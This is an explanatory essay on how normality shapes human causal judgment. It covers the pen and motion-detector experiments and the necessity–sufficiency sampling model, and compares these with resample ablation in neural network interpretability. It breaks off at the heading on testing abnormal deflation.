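# Normality in human causal judgment, counterfactual sampling models, and resample ablation

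## Background: causal selection, causal models and ablation

Causal selection means singling out one or a few of the factors that contributed to an outcome as its cause. Suppose lightning strikes a forest floor covered in dry leaves, and the forest burns. The fire needed both the lightning and the leaves, yet most people would say that the lightning caused it. Psychologists have found that such choices depend in regular ways on how normal each factor was. One family of theories explains this by supposing that people imagine other ways things could have gone, and that normal alternatives come to mind more often than strange ones. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, use a procedure called resample ablation that looks rather similar. They replace a value inside the network with one that the same part of the network produced in another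 case, and then measure how the output changes.

### Relevance and selection

Every event has many causes, as Quillien and Lucas (2023) point out in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, yet people pick one without effort. Woodward (2026), in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, distinguishes which factors were causally relevant to an outcome, such as the fire, from which of those factors people select. Roughly, a factor is causally relevant if the outcome depends on it when one holds the other factors fixed. The fire would not have happened without the lightning or without the leaves, so the two are equally relevant. Selection adds a ranking, as *Plural Causes*, a paper on causal language, describes it. Psychologists usually measure selection by asking participants how far they agree, on a seven-point scale, that a given factor caused the outcome. Some instead ask participants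 to choose between two "because" sentences, with largely the same results.

The standard example in philosophy uses oxygen instead of dry leaves. Woodward avoids oxygen because Cheng and Novick found in a 1991 experiment that people do not count a factor as a cause at all if it is always present. Dry leaves are common but not always present, so they are a clearer example of a factor that people accept as relevant but do not select as the cause.

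Some causal judgments seem to involve no selection. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw broke the bottle, whether she throws rocks every day or has never thrown one before. Woodward cites supporting evidence from forthcoming experiments with simulated collisions, in which people rated the cause that got there first at the top of the scale and the other at zero, however often each occurred. In cases like the fire, the ratings for both factors typically fall between these extremes.

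Not everyone accepts the division. Woodward quotes the psychologists Morris and colleagues, who treat both questions as one process that grades every factor, giving zero to the colour of a camper's shirt, a little to the oxygen and a lot to the match. Woodward answers that judgments may draw on the same ingredients and still serve different purposes. That seems right, and the bottle example is hard to explain otherwise. Philosophers long neglected selection, and David Lewis dismissed it as "invidious discrimination" in 1973.

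### Two kinds of norm

In this literature, normality covers both statistical norms, which concern what usually happens, and prescriptive norms, which concern what ought to happen. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, illustrate statistical norms with the weather in Oregon, where winters tend to be cloudy, so a sunny one would violate the norm. For prescriptive norms, someone may believe that the police ought to grant criminal defendants certain rights but seldom do. For that person, a failure to grant the rights still violates a norm.

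The English word "normal" can have either sense. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, suggest that people often use one kind of norm as a stand-in for the other, as when they consider how people should behave instead of working out how often people behave that way. This can lead to mistakes. Within the last century or so, schools forced left-handed children to write with the right hand, as if left-handedness were improper because most people are right-handed. Halpern and Hitchcock also count norms of proper functioning as prescriptive, since there is a way that a heart or a car engine ought to work, even though a broken engine has done nothing immoral.

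Icard and colleagues combine the two kinds of norm into a single notion, on which an event is abnormal to the extent that it violates either kind. They do this because, empirically, both kinds shift causal ratings in the same direction. A professor who takes a pen against department rules gets a higher causal rating for the resulting trouble, much as a rare event does. They leave open how the mind combines the two kinds.

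Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) propose in *Cause and Norm* that norms affect causal judgments indirectly. On their account, causal intuitions depend on counterfactuals, which are thoughts about what would have happened had something been different, and norms influence which counterfactuals seem relevant.

### Causal models and interventions

To work out what would have happened, we need a description of what depends on what. A causal model describes this with a set of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others. The simplest useful model has two causes and an outcome. Let C be 1 if lightning strikes, A be 1 if a second factor is present, and E be 1 if there is a fire. Each variable is 0 otherwise. C and A are independent, meaning that neither influences the other and learning the value of one gives no information about the other.

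In a conjunctive structure, the outcome occurs only if both causes occur, written E = min(C, A). The lightning and the dry leaves are an example. In a disjunctive structure, either cause alone is enough, so E = max(C, A). Halpern and Hitchcock also use a fire to illustrate this structure, with an arsonist's match as the second factor.

| C | A | E, conjunctive | E, disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
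| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row describes the situation in the experiments that matter most here, where both factors were present and the outcome occurred. The two structures give the same outcome in that row but differ in what would have happened otherwise.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The knob controls the gas, the gas and the igniter together control the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. If somebody forces the flame to low by some independent means, one models this by replacing the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leaving every other equation alone. The meat then comes out rare, while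 the knob and the gas stay on high, because an intervention affects only variables downstream of it. Merely seeing a low flame, by contrast, would be evidence that somebody had turned the knob down.

In the fire example with both factors present, do(C = 0) removes the lightning. In the conjunctive structure, E becomes 0 and the forest survives. In the disjunctive structure, E stays at 1 because the match is still there.

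These equations determine which variables are causally relevant, but not which one people will select as the cause. In the conjunctive structure, C and A are interchangeable because min(C, A) equals min(A, C), so any score based only on the equation and the actual values must be the same for the lightning and the leaves. People nevertheless treat the two differently. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a general version of this problem, in which cases with the same pattern of dependence draw different causal judgments, and they address it by adding information about normality to the model. They do not think this makes all of causation subjective, because once someone has chosen the variables, there is a fact about which equations are correct, and norms enter only when people attribute an outcome to a particular cause.

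### Imagining alternatives by sampling

Sampling models add the information about normality as probabilities. Suppose C is 1 with probability 0.1, because lightning is rare, and A is 1 with probability 0.8. Sampling from the model means drawing a value for each cause according to these probabilities and then computing the outcome from the equation.

Two rolls of a ten-sided die can simulate one imagined round. Lightning strikes only on a 1, and the first roll is 7, so C = 0. The second factor is present on any number from 1 to 8, and the second roll is 3, so A = 1. With these values, the imagined forest does not burn in the conjunctive structure, where E = min(0, 1) = 0, but it does in the disjunctive structure, where E = max(0, 1) = 1. Over very many rounds, a fire would occur 8% of the time in the conjunctive structure (0.1 × 0.8) and 82% of the time in the disjunctive one (1 − 0.9 × 0.2).

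The probabilities in such a model are sampling propensities. A sampling propensity is the probability that a person imagines a given value, which may differ from the probability that the value occurs. Icard and colleagues suppose that sampling propensity rises with both kinds of normality. They cite earlier studies in which people asked to supply an alternative to a story tended to offer both frequent possibilities and good ones.

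Icard and colleagues did not directly test whether people's minds work through rounds like these, and they note that their formula would still hold if the weights stood for normality itself and no sampling took place. There is better evidence that people simulate alternatives of some sort. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, reviews experiments with short animations in which one ball knocks another through a gate. In the model Gerstenberg tests, a person mentally removes the first ball and runs the scene forward several times, with a little random error in the second ball's path each time. If the second ball misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model gives a 75% probability that the first ball caused it to go through.

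Across 18 clips, participants' agreement that the first ball was the cause correlated at 0.96 with another group's belief that the second ball would otherwise have missed. Among participants judging causation, about a quarter of the rapid eye movements before the collision ended near the path the second ball would have taken alone, compared with 8% among those who only judged where the ball ended up. These results are good evidence for simulation, but they do not show that normal alternatives come to mind more often than abnormal ones, because the randomness in these scenes lies in the motion of a ball and is unrelated to norms.

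### Replacing activations in a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers that govern those steps, so nobody has written down what each part is for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) define a component as any part that takes in a signal, processes it and passes on a result. A component may be a single artificial neuron or a whole layer of them. Its activation is the value it takes on a given input, often a long list of numbers treated as one value.

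Researchers can read every activation in a network that they have on their own machines. This can show that information is present at some point in the network, but not whether later steps use it. To find out whether a component matters, researchers replace its activation, run the rest of the computation and see whether the output changes. They call this replacement ablation when the aim is to remove the component's contribution.

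In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain a related use of replacement to people with no background in the field. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter runs the first sentence and saves one activation. The experimenter then runs the second sentence twice, first unchanged and then with the saved activation in place of the original one. If the output changes to Paris, that activation was sufficient to carry the difference between the two sentences. If the output is still Rome, the relevant information was somewhere else.

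This is an intervention in the same sense as in the gas grill example. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat the network as a causal model in which the input comes from outside, the activations and output depend on it, and replacing an activation is do(Z = z). A researcher can inspect a network's equations and carry out the alternative run, which a person thinking about a forest fire can only imagine. Some of the same difficulties still arise. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated for part of the effect. A small change in the output therefore does not prove that a component contributed nothing, just as a fire that still occurs under do(C = 0) does not prove that the lightning was irrelevant when a match was burning too.

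Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, commonly zero, the component's mean activation over a dataset, or its activation on another input. In resample ablation, that other input is drawn at random from a dataset. The choice of replacement can change the result. Suppose a component's activation is 2 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, and a later step fires only if it receives more than 5. On the current input the activation is 10, so the later step fires. Replacing the activation with zero stops the step from firing. With the mean, which is 6, the step still fires, as though the component did not matter. Resample ablation stops it half the time.

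According to McGrath and colleagues, mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many separate replacements. In the example, the component never produces either 0 or 6. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. McGrath and colleagues think resample ablation is probably the most principled method because every replacement is a naturally occurring activation.

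Replacing an activation with an ordinary value can mislead too. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a network's performance. It may delete information about the present input, or it may "spoof" the later steps by inserting information about a different input. The Eiffel Tower activation does both, since it removes information about Rome and inserts information about Paris. They want a measure of importance to count only the deletion, and by that standard a resampled value is a flawed replacement however natural it is.

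The choice of ablation method affects results in real networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies circuits, small sub-networks that carry out a task, and reports that they performed slightly better on the range of inputs they were derived from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place all three methods on a single scale that runs from a component's actual activation to its activation on an input with the opposite answer. On this scale, the strength of a resample ablation depends on which input the replacement activation comes from.

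The result of an ablation therefore depends on the replacement distribution, meaning the inputs from which replacements are drawn and how often each occurs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that researchers often leave this choice implicit. In a sampling model of human judgment, normality plays a corresponding role by making some alternatives more likely than others. But drawing a replacement from ordinary inputs may not be the same operation as imagining a normal alternative, because a dataset records how often things happen and has no obvious way to represent what ought to happen. If the two operations did match, ablation might model which component people would intuitively call the cause. It might still not be a good standard for explaining what a network does, because people's intuitions about causes may not be the right basis for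 that standard.

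## The professor who took a pen: norm violations and causal ratings

Any comparison between ablation and human judgment depends on whether rules affect causal ratings in their own right. People mostly follow rules, so someone who breaks one has usually also done something uncommon, and the ratings might reflect only that. In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published an experiment that separates rule-breaking from rarity, and much of the later research on norms and causation reuses their story.

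### The pen experiment

In an earlier thought experiment of Knobe's, a company's computer system crashes if two people use it at once, so the company permits logins only from the ground floor. One day Lauren logs in there at the same moment as Jane logs in upstairs, against the policy, and the system crashes. It would have kept running if either of them had stayed away, but Livengood, Sytsma and Rose later confirmed in *Following the FAD* that people without training in philosophy more readily say that Jane caused the crash than that Lauren did. The philosopher Julia Driver suggested that judgments of this kind might reflect what is usual instead of what is permissible. Employees presumably seldom defy company policy, so Jane's login would be unusual as well as forbidden.

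Knobe and Fraser wrote a story in which the forbidden act is also a common one. The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors should buy their own. In practice both groups usually take them, although the receptionist has emailed the professors several times about the rule. One Monday morning Professor Smith and an assistant meet at the desk, and each takes a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

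Participants rated how much they agreed with two statements, "Professor Smith caused the problem" and "The administrative assistant caused the problem". McDonald recounts in *Norms in Actual Causation* that they overwhelmingly agreed with the first but not the second. The story has a conjunctive structure, because the receptionist would still have had a pen if either person had left one behind. Each of them did what members of their group usually do, so Driver's suggestion cannot explain the difference.

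A professor and an assistant differ in more than permission, though, and participants might hold a professor to a higher standard whatever the rules. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe addressed this in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* by keeping the people the same and changing the rule. Some of their 399 participants read the original story. The others read a version in which professors and assistants may both take pens, and both usually do. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that Professor Smith caused the problem averaged 4.82 when he broke a rule and 2.39 when he did not. Professors usually took pens in both versions, so the difference comes from the rule.

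Icard and colleagues call this pattern, in which a factor in a conjunctive structure gets a higher causal rating when it is abnormal, abnormal inflation. They also cite a 2008 study by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which people with opposite moral views about abortion and euthanasia also made opposite judgments about whether the person who performed the act was a cause. The norms that matter seem to be the ones that the person judging accepts.

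### What people usually do

The evidence about frequency is older. In 1986 the psychologists Hilton and Slugoski argued that when an outcome needed several conditions, people pick as the cause the one that is abnormal compared with what usually happens. Icard and colleagues illustrate this by reversing the oxygen example. If people struck matches all the time and a fire broke out only on the rare occasions when oxygen was present, oxygen would look much more like the cause.

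Roxborough and Cumby tested the two kinds of norm against each other in 2009. In their version of the pen story, assistants may take pens but never do, while professors may not but always do. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not, even though the assistant's act was the statistically unusual one, so the prescriptive norm outweighed the statistical one.

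It is less clear that the statistical norm had any effect. Roxborough and Cumby predicted a higher rating for the assistant than in Knobe and Fraser's experiment, since taking a pen was now unusual for an assistant, but they found no significant difference. They then compared the professor's ratings across the two experiments, and these did differ. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, distrusted this comparison because Roxborough and Cumby had not planned it in advance, the participants were students in two different countries, and one of the samples contained 18 people.

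Sytsma and colleagues therefore tested the versions side by side with 151 participants. How common pen-taking was among professors or assistants made no significant difference to the ratings. Because the rule could have masked a weaker effect, they removed it from the story and tried again with 183 people, but still found no difference.

Sytsma and colleagues then separated what is usual for a group from what is usual for a person. Suppose that one in ten philosophy professors at a university smokes during seminar breaks. Smoking is unusual for that group but usual for a professor who smokes at every break. When the researchers rewrote the pen story to describe each person's own habits, participants gave a higher causal rating to someone who habitually took pens, the opposite of abnormal inflation. In one version, they rated the assistant, who had permission and took pens constantly, higher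 than the professor, who broke the rule but seldom took them. A last experiment, with 760 participants and 16 versions of the story, again showed an effect of personal habit and none of group custom.

This is a serious problem for the idea that any departure from what is usual raises a causal rating. But the pen story doesn't rule out a separate effect of frequency, because somebody in it may be at fault and a habit can make the fault worse. Cases where fault hardly arises, such as games of chance and the videos of moving balls described below, provide better evidence.

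### Responsibility, blame or alternatives

Sytsma and colleagues had predicted both of their results from what they call the responsibility view. On this view, people who say that someone caused an outcome typically mean something close to "that person is responsible for it". A person who jaywalks every day and eventually causes an accident seems more responsible than one who jaywalks once, because the habit made an accident more likely. What other people do matters much less, because "everybody was doing it" is a poor excuse. Livengood and colleagues conclude that theories of causation would match ordinary judgments better if they relied on prescriptive norms instead of typicality.

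The psychologist Mark Alicke also traces the effect to morality but sees it as a bias. In his view, people overestimate how much a wrongdoer caused because they want to blame that person. On the responsibility view, participants make no mistake, since they take the question to be about responsibility and answer it as such.

Studies suggest that judgments of cause and blame are closely related. Alicke found in 1992 that people's causal judgments depend on whether a person's motives are socially desirable. Lagnado and Channon found in 2008 that causal and blame ratings were highly correlated, and that changes to a story affected both similarly. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* describes a case in which two agents, A and B, contribute to a death. Participants put the chance that the victim would have died anyway at 15% without A and 23% without B, so A seemed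 more necessary. Yet overall they rated B as more of a cause and more to blame. These findings don't show which judgment influences the other, since seeing someone as the cause of a death is also a reason to blame them.

The third explanation uses counterfactuals and needs neither blame nor a moral sense of "cause". In McDonald's account of the pen story, people correct the violation in imagination and leave alone whatever already conforms to the norms. They imagine that the professor takes no pen while the assistant still does. The receptionist then has a pen and no problem arises, so the professor's act made a difference. To judge the assistant, they start from this corrected situation and imagine that the assistant takes no pen either. There is no problem whether or not the assistant takes a pen, so the assistant's act made no difference. Sampling models replace this all-or-nothing choice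 with probabilities, so that people often imagine the professor leaving the pens alone and only occasionally imagine the assistant doing so.

Phillips and colleagues tested part of this directly. Participants read a short conversation in which one character says that Professor Smith could have left the pen, and another replies that this possibility is not relevant. The researchers used participants' agreement with the reply to measure how relevant the alternative seemed to them. On a 7-point scale, relevance averaged 5.08 when the professor broke the rule and 3.42 when he had permission. In a statistical analysis, relevance accounted for part of the rule's effect on causal ratings. However, the data also fitted the reverse order, in which the rule changes the causal rating, which then changes how relevant the alternative seems.

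A second experiment used only the version where everyone may take pens. One group summarised the story, while the other wrote about what else the professor could have decided to do. The second group gave him a causal rating of 3.04, compared with 2.34 in the first. Thinking about alternatives raised the rating even though the professor had broken no rule. But the increase was less than a third of the rule's effect, and on average both groups still disagreed that he had caused the problem.

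Sytsma (2023), in *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions*, acknowledges that this looks like compelling evidence for the third explanation. But asking what else the professor could have done may hint that he ought to have done it, and participants may then have judged him a little more responsible.

Phillips and colleagues found the same pattern in judgments that do not involve the word "cause". Participants read about a captain who could keep his ship afloat in a storm only by throwing something heavy overboard. They agreed that he was forced to act when he threw his wife's cargo overboard (5.56 out of 7) but not when he threw his wife overboard (2.54). An ambiguity in "cause" cannot explain this, because the question was about force, but a wish to blame the captain could.

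### Objects that nobody can blame

If the effect comes from blame or moral responsibility, it should not extend to objects. In 2016 Samland and Waldmann reported evidence that it does not. In their story, a man tells his two gardeners, Alex and Benni, to use only one brand of fertiliser, because he has read that mixing brands can damage plants. Alex uses the permitted brand, Benni uses another, and the plants they both tend dry up. Benni's violation affected judgments about whether he caused the damage, but not about whether his fertiliser did. Benni's knowledge also mattered, for instance whether anyone had told him the rule. Samland and Waldmann proposed that "cause" has two meanings, and that people take a question about a gardener to be about moral responsibility and a question about a chemical to be about its physical contribution.

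They assumed that someone who imagines an alternative changes the whole event, gardener and fertiliser together, which should have raised both ratings. Phillips and Kominsky (2017) questioned this assumption in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*. They repeated the experiment but first asked participants which alternatives were relevant to consider. The causal judgments were the same as before, and the relevance judgments followed much the same pattern. People apparently imagine Benni acting differently without imagining the chemical any differently, so the fertiliser result also fits the counterfactual explanation.

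Their next experiment tested a case where the explanations make different predictions. A vending machine in a university department gives out pencils and erasers. Professor Smith pulls the red lever, an assistant pulls the black one, and later a student who needs a pencil for a test cannot get one. In the plain version, both levers deliver pencils and both people may use them. In a second version, professors may not take pencils from the machine. In a third, nobody breaks a rule, but the red lever is faulty, and the professor, who wants an eraser, gets one along with a broken pencil. Some participants chose whether the professor, the assistant, or both caused the problem. Others chose between the red lever, the black lever, or both.

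When the professor broke the rule, participants favoured him as the cause but did not similarly favour his lever. The reverse held when the lever malfunctioned. The malfunction could not count as a rare event, because the story described it as frequent and participants rated it as likely. They also saw nothing morally wrong in the professor's pulling the faulty lever, so the remaining explanation is that the lever violated a norm of proper functioning. *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (Kominsky and Phillips, 2019) reports a longer series of experiments with the same result, in which malfunctions affect judgments about tools in much the same way as immoral acts affect judgments about people.

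Alicke's account has difficulty explaining the lever result, because there is no one to blame. A second, moral meaning of "cause" does not explain it, because a lever cannot be morally responsible. Defenders of these views could add a separate explanation for faulty objects, but they would then need different explanations for wrongdoing, malfunctions and improbable events, all of which have similar effects. They could also argue that the wording of stories leads people to treat objects as if they were agents. Defenders of the responsibility view could use "responsible" in the sense that a worn tyre is responsible for a crash, but they would give up the moral content that distinguished their view. Blame may still have an additional effect when the factor is a person, which the lever experiment does not rule out.

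A further experiment by Phillips and Kominsky addresses the worry that asking about alternatives hints at wrongdoing. All participants read the plain version, then described how the professor might have acted differently, how the red lever might have worked differently, or what had happened. On a scale from 0 to 100, the professor's causal rating was 33 when people described alternatives to his action, 24 when they described alternatives for the lever and 18 when they retold the story. The lever's rating was 20 when people described alternatives for the lever, 10 when they described alternatives to the professor's action and 9 when they retold the story. A hint of moral fault could explain the increase for the professor, but hardly the increase for the lever. All of these ratings are low, so imagining an alternative to a factor makes it seem more causal but does not make people see it as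 the cause.

Counterfactuals may also help explain why people treat agents and objects differently. In *Causal reasoning across agents and objects*, Gonzalez, Gerstenberg and Phillips (2023) studied a disjunctive structure in which objects appeared either animate or inanimate. Differences in participants' counterfactual judgments mediated the effect of apparent animacy on causal attribution.

### Outcomes that have not happened yet

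People might blame Professor Smith both because he broke a rule and because the receptionist suffered as a result. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) distinguish these reasons in *The good, the bad, and the timely* and ask how much each contributes to causal selection. If blame is a reaction to a bad result, removing the result should weaken the effect of norms.

Henne, O'Neill and colleagues, in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, removed it by stopping the action early. Their participants watched videos of about 15 seconds in which two balls collide and one of them travels towards a forked tube and a goal. A paddle either moves to block part of the tube or stays still. Before each video, participants learned either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it was about to do. The video ended before the ball arrived, and participants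 chose what would cause it to reach the goal: the collision, the paddle's movement or lack of movement, the shape of the tube, or another event.

Participants more often chose whichever factor violated the norm. In the first experiment, which had 275 participants, a violation multiplied the odds that a factor was chosen by 2.7 to 14, depending on the video. People also tended to choose whatever had happened most recently, which probably explains some of the variation between videos.

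A paddle with instructions could seem too much like a person, so in their last experiment, with 211 participants, Henne and colleagues gave no instructions and used frequency alone. One group watched five videos in which the balls never collided, and the other watched five in which the paddle moved to block the ball. Everyone then saw the balls collide while the paddle stayed still. The first group more often chose the collision as the future cause, and the second more often chose the paddle's failure to move. This is better evidence for the effect of statistical norms than the pen studies, because no one in the video does anything wrong.

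The researchers also varied how much the balls resembled agents. Some participants read that the balls were mechanical objects, while others saw balls with smiling faces and read that people controlled them. The faces made the first ball's collision seem more intentional, but they did not significantly change which factor people selected. However, the faces may have slightly altered the effect of the norm (p = 0.09), and a larger sample might confirm that.

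Another finding is more favourable to the responsibility view. When Henne and colleagues added participants' ratings of the first ball's responsibility to their statistical model, the effect of the norm was no longer significant. They point out that giving the balls faces did not significantly raise these ratings, and that "responsible" may just mean "causal" here. That interpretation seems more natural, since someone can call one ball responsible for another's movement without any moral thought.

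Blame accounts that begin with a reaction to a good or bad outcome do not predict these results, because the outcome had not yet happened and a ball reaching a goal harms nobody. Their defenders could appeal to blame that people expect to feel later, but they would have to explain how this applies to a paddle. The responsibility view handles the timing better, because one can ask in advance who will be responsible for something, but it has more trouble with balls and paddles. The counterfactual explanation needs no change, because before the ball arrives people can imagine the paddle moving as easily as they can afterwards.

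Several of these processes may operate together when the factor is a person. Icard and colleagues accept that any of the rival theories might predict abnormal inflation considered alone. They look for a difference between the theories in other causal structures, especially disjunctive ones, where an abnormal factor can receive a lower causal rating. A wish to blame can't easily explain that lower rating.

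## Two people and a motion detector: the necessity–sufficiency model

The pen experiments measured how breaking a rule changes the causal rating of the person who broke it. A violation can also change the rating of someone who did nothing unusual. In the 1870 case of Carter v. Towne, a seller let a child buy gunpowder. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could find and reach it, and the child found it and was injured. Because the mother and aunt had been negligent, the court decided that the seller had not caused the injuries.

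Psychologists call this effect, in which one factor gets a lower causal rating because the other is abnormal, supersession. It also occurs in the pen story. Halpern and Hitchcock report data from Sytsma and colleagues in which average agreement that the assistant caused the problem was 2.51 out of 7 when the professor broke a rule and 3.53 when he had permission, although nothing about the assistant had changed.

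### Supersession and its limits

Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) considered two simple explanations in *Causal superseding*. One is that people want to excuse whoever behaved well, so they deny that this person caused the harm. That motive should disappear when the outcome is good, because there is no harm to excuse. In one experiment, two colleagues, Billy and Suzy, open files on a central computer at the same moment, which unexpectedly deletes some emails. In one version the emails contain viruses, and participants rated the deletion as very good. Suzy's causal rating was still lower when Billy was breaking a rule by using the computer (2.90) than when he was allowed to use it (4.27).

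The other explanation is that people treat causation as a fixed total, so the more they assign to Billy, the less they can assign to Suzy. To test this, Kominsky and colleagues varied the causal structure. Billy and Suzy work in an office with a motion detector. Suzy is supposed to arrive at nine, and Billy is either supposed to arrive then too or has been told to stay away. They both arrive at nine, and the detector goes off. In the conjunctive version, it responds only to two or more people, while in the disjunctive version one person is enough. The 234 participants included in the analysis rated how much they agreed that Suzy caused the detector to go off.

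Another experiment, with 107 participants, used chance instead of a rule. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice in a board game. In the conjunctive version he wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice total is high enough, and in the disjunctive version either is sufficient. The required total is either more than 2 (a 35 in 36 chance) or more than 11 (a 1 in 36 chance). Alex gets heads and a 12, and participants rated the extent to which he won because of the coin flip.

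| Factor rated | Structure | Other factor abnormal | Other factor normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's arrival | Conjunctive | 2.46 | 4.11 |
| Suzy's arrival | Disjunctive | 4.53 | 4.62 |
| Coin flip | Conjunctive | 2.88 | 5.19 |
| Coin flip | Disjunctive | 4.46 | 4.27 |

Supersession occurred in both conjunctive versions, but the small differences in the disjunctive versions were not statistically significant. If people were dividing up a fixed amount of causation, it is hard to see why they would stop when one person is enough to set off the detector.

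Kominsky and colleagues explain the pattern by sufficiency, meaning whether the factor would still have brought about the outcome if other things had been different. In the conjunctive version, Suzy's arrival set off the detector only because Billy came too. When Billy was told to stay away, people readily imagine him staying away, and in that case Suzy's arrival wouldn't have set off the detector. Her arrival therefore seems less sufficient. In the disjunctive version, she would have set off the detector whatever Billy did, so it doesn't matter how readily people imagine him staying away.

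Kominsky and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete, because it does not explain why the person who breaks the rule is rated higher. Whether Billy's arrival was sufficient depends on Suzy, and she behaves the same way in every version.

### The sampling algorithm

*Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe, 2016) added the missing consideration of necessity, which is whether the outcome would not have occurred without the factor. Icard and colleagues then developed this proposal into what is now called the necessity–sufficiency model.

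Icard and Knobe suppose that people sample a few of the ways things could have gone, because there are far too many to consider them all. They add that the sample might not follow the real probabilities. For example, someone watching another person struggle with a puzzle tends to think of good moves the person could have made, even unlikely ones, because the observer is interested in the solution.

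Suppose that C, A and E all occurred, and someone is judging how far C caused E. Write P(C) for the sampling propensity of C = 1, and P(A) for that of A = 1. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample a value for C. It is 1 with probability P(C) and 0 otherwise.
2. If the value is 0, test necessity. Set C to 0, hold A at its actual value of 1, and work out E. The round scores 1 if E does not occur and 0 if it does.
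3. If the value is 1, test sufficiency. Set C to 1, sample A afresh, and work out E. The round scores 1 if E occurs and 0 if it does not.
4. Repeat for many rounds and take the average score. This is the causal strength of C.

A round that begins by imagining Billy away from the office tests whether he was necessary for the detector to go off, while one that begins by imagining him there tests whether his presence was sufficient, given whatever Suzy might have done.

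Icard and colleagues treat A differently in the two tests, following Woodward's suggestion that people judge necessity in the actual situation but expect a sufficient cause to remain sufficient when the background changes. Billy's arrival was still necessary even if only some accident of that morning made it so, but people hesitate to call it the cause if only an accident made it sufficient.

Holding A fixed in the necessity test affects the predictions. If the test also sampled A afresh, then in a disjunctive structure C would score 1 − P(A)(1 − P(C)), which rises as A becomes less normal. The model would then predict a higher rating for Suzy when Billy had instructions to stay away, but participants did not rate her higher. For more complex structures, Icard and colleagues leave open which variables a person holds fixed.

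### Deriving the scores

With enough rounds, the average approaches a value we can calculate directly. A fraction 1 − P(C) of the rounds test necessity, and the other P(C) test sufficiency.

In a conjunctive structure, removing C always prevents E, so every necessity test succeeds. A sufficiency test succeeds only if the fresh sample of A is 1, which has probability P(A). The strength of C is therefore

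(1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A) = 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)).

In a disjunctive structure, removing C never prevents E, because A is still there. Every necessity test fails. Setting C to 1 always produces E, so every sufficiency test succeeds, and the strength of C is

(1 − P(C)) × 0 + P(C) × 1 = P(C).

If P(C) = 0.1 and P(A) = 0.9 in a conjunctive structure, C is abnormal and A is normal. In 1,000 rounds measuring C's strength, C is absent in about 900, and all of these score. C is present in the other 100, and about 90 of these score because A is also present. The total is 990, so C's strength is 0.99. In 1,000 rounds measuring A's strength, A is absent in only about 100, and all of these score. A is present in the other 900, but only about 90 of these score because C is usually absent. The total is 190, so A's strength is 0.19. The abnormal factor has a far higher strength, although the same equation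 applies to both.

In a disjunctive structure with the same numbers, C scores 0.1 and A scores 0.9. The order is reversed, so the normal factor, A, now looks like the cause.

Changing one propensity at a time shows how the model produces the other effects. The table gives the strength of C in each case.

| P(C) | P(A) | C, conjunctive | C, disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
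| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Making C abnormal raises its score in the conjunctive structure, from 0.91 to 0.99 if A is normal and from 0.19 to 0.91 if A is abnormal. This effect, called abnormal inflation, occurs because C is always necessary but not always sufficient, and people test necessity more often when C is abnormal. Making A abnormal lowers C's conjunctive score, for instance from 0.91 to 0.19, which is called supersession. In the disjunctive structure, changing P(A) does not affect C's score, as with Suzy and the coin flip.

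The remaining effect, abnormal deflation, occurs in the disjunctive case, where making C abnormal lowers its score from 0.90 to 0.10. C is always sufficient in this case but never necessary, so its score falls when the model tests necessity more often.

Older measures of causal strength do not produce this combination. A common one, ΔP, subtracts the probability of the outcome without C from its probability with C, which gives P(A) in a conjunctive structure and 1 − P(A) in a disjunctive one. Neither value depends on P(C), so ΔP predicts no inflation. It also wrongly predicts that Suzy's disjunctive rating will depend on Billy. Another measure subtracts the overall probability of the outcome from its probability with C. It produces inflation and supersession, but its disjunctive value, (1 − P(C))(1 − P(A)), falls as C becomes more normal, so it predicts inflation in the disjunctive structure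 too. Icard and colleagues found no existing measure that produced more than two of the three patterns then known, and none of those they set out in detail predicted deflation. They add that many of these measures had other purposes, such as estimating how strongly one kind of event generally influences another.

### Testing abnormal deflation

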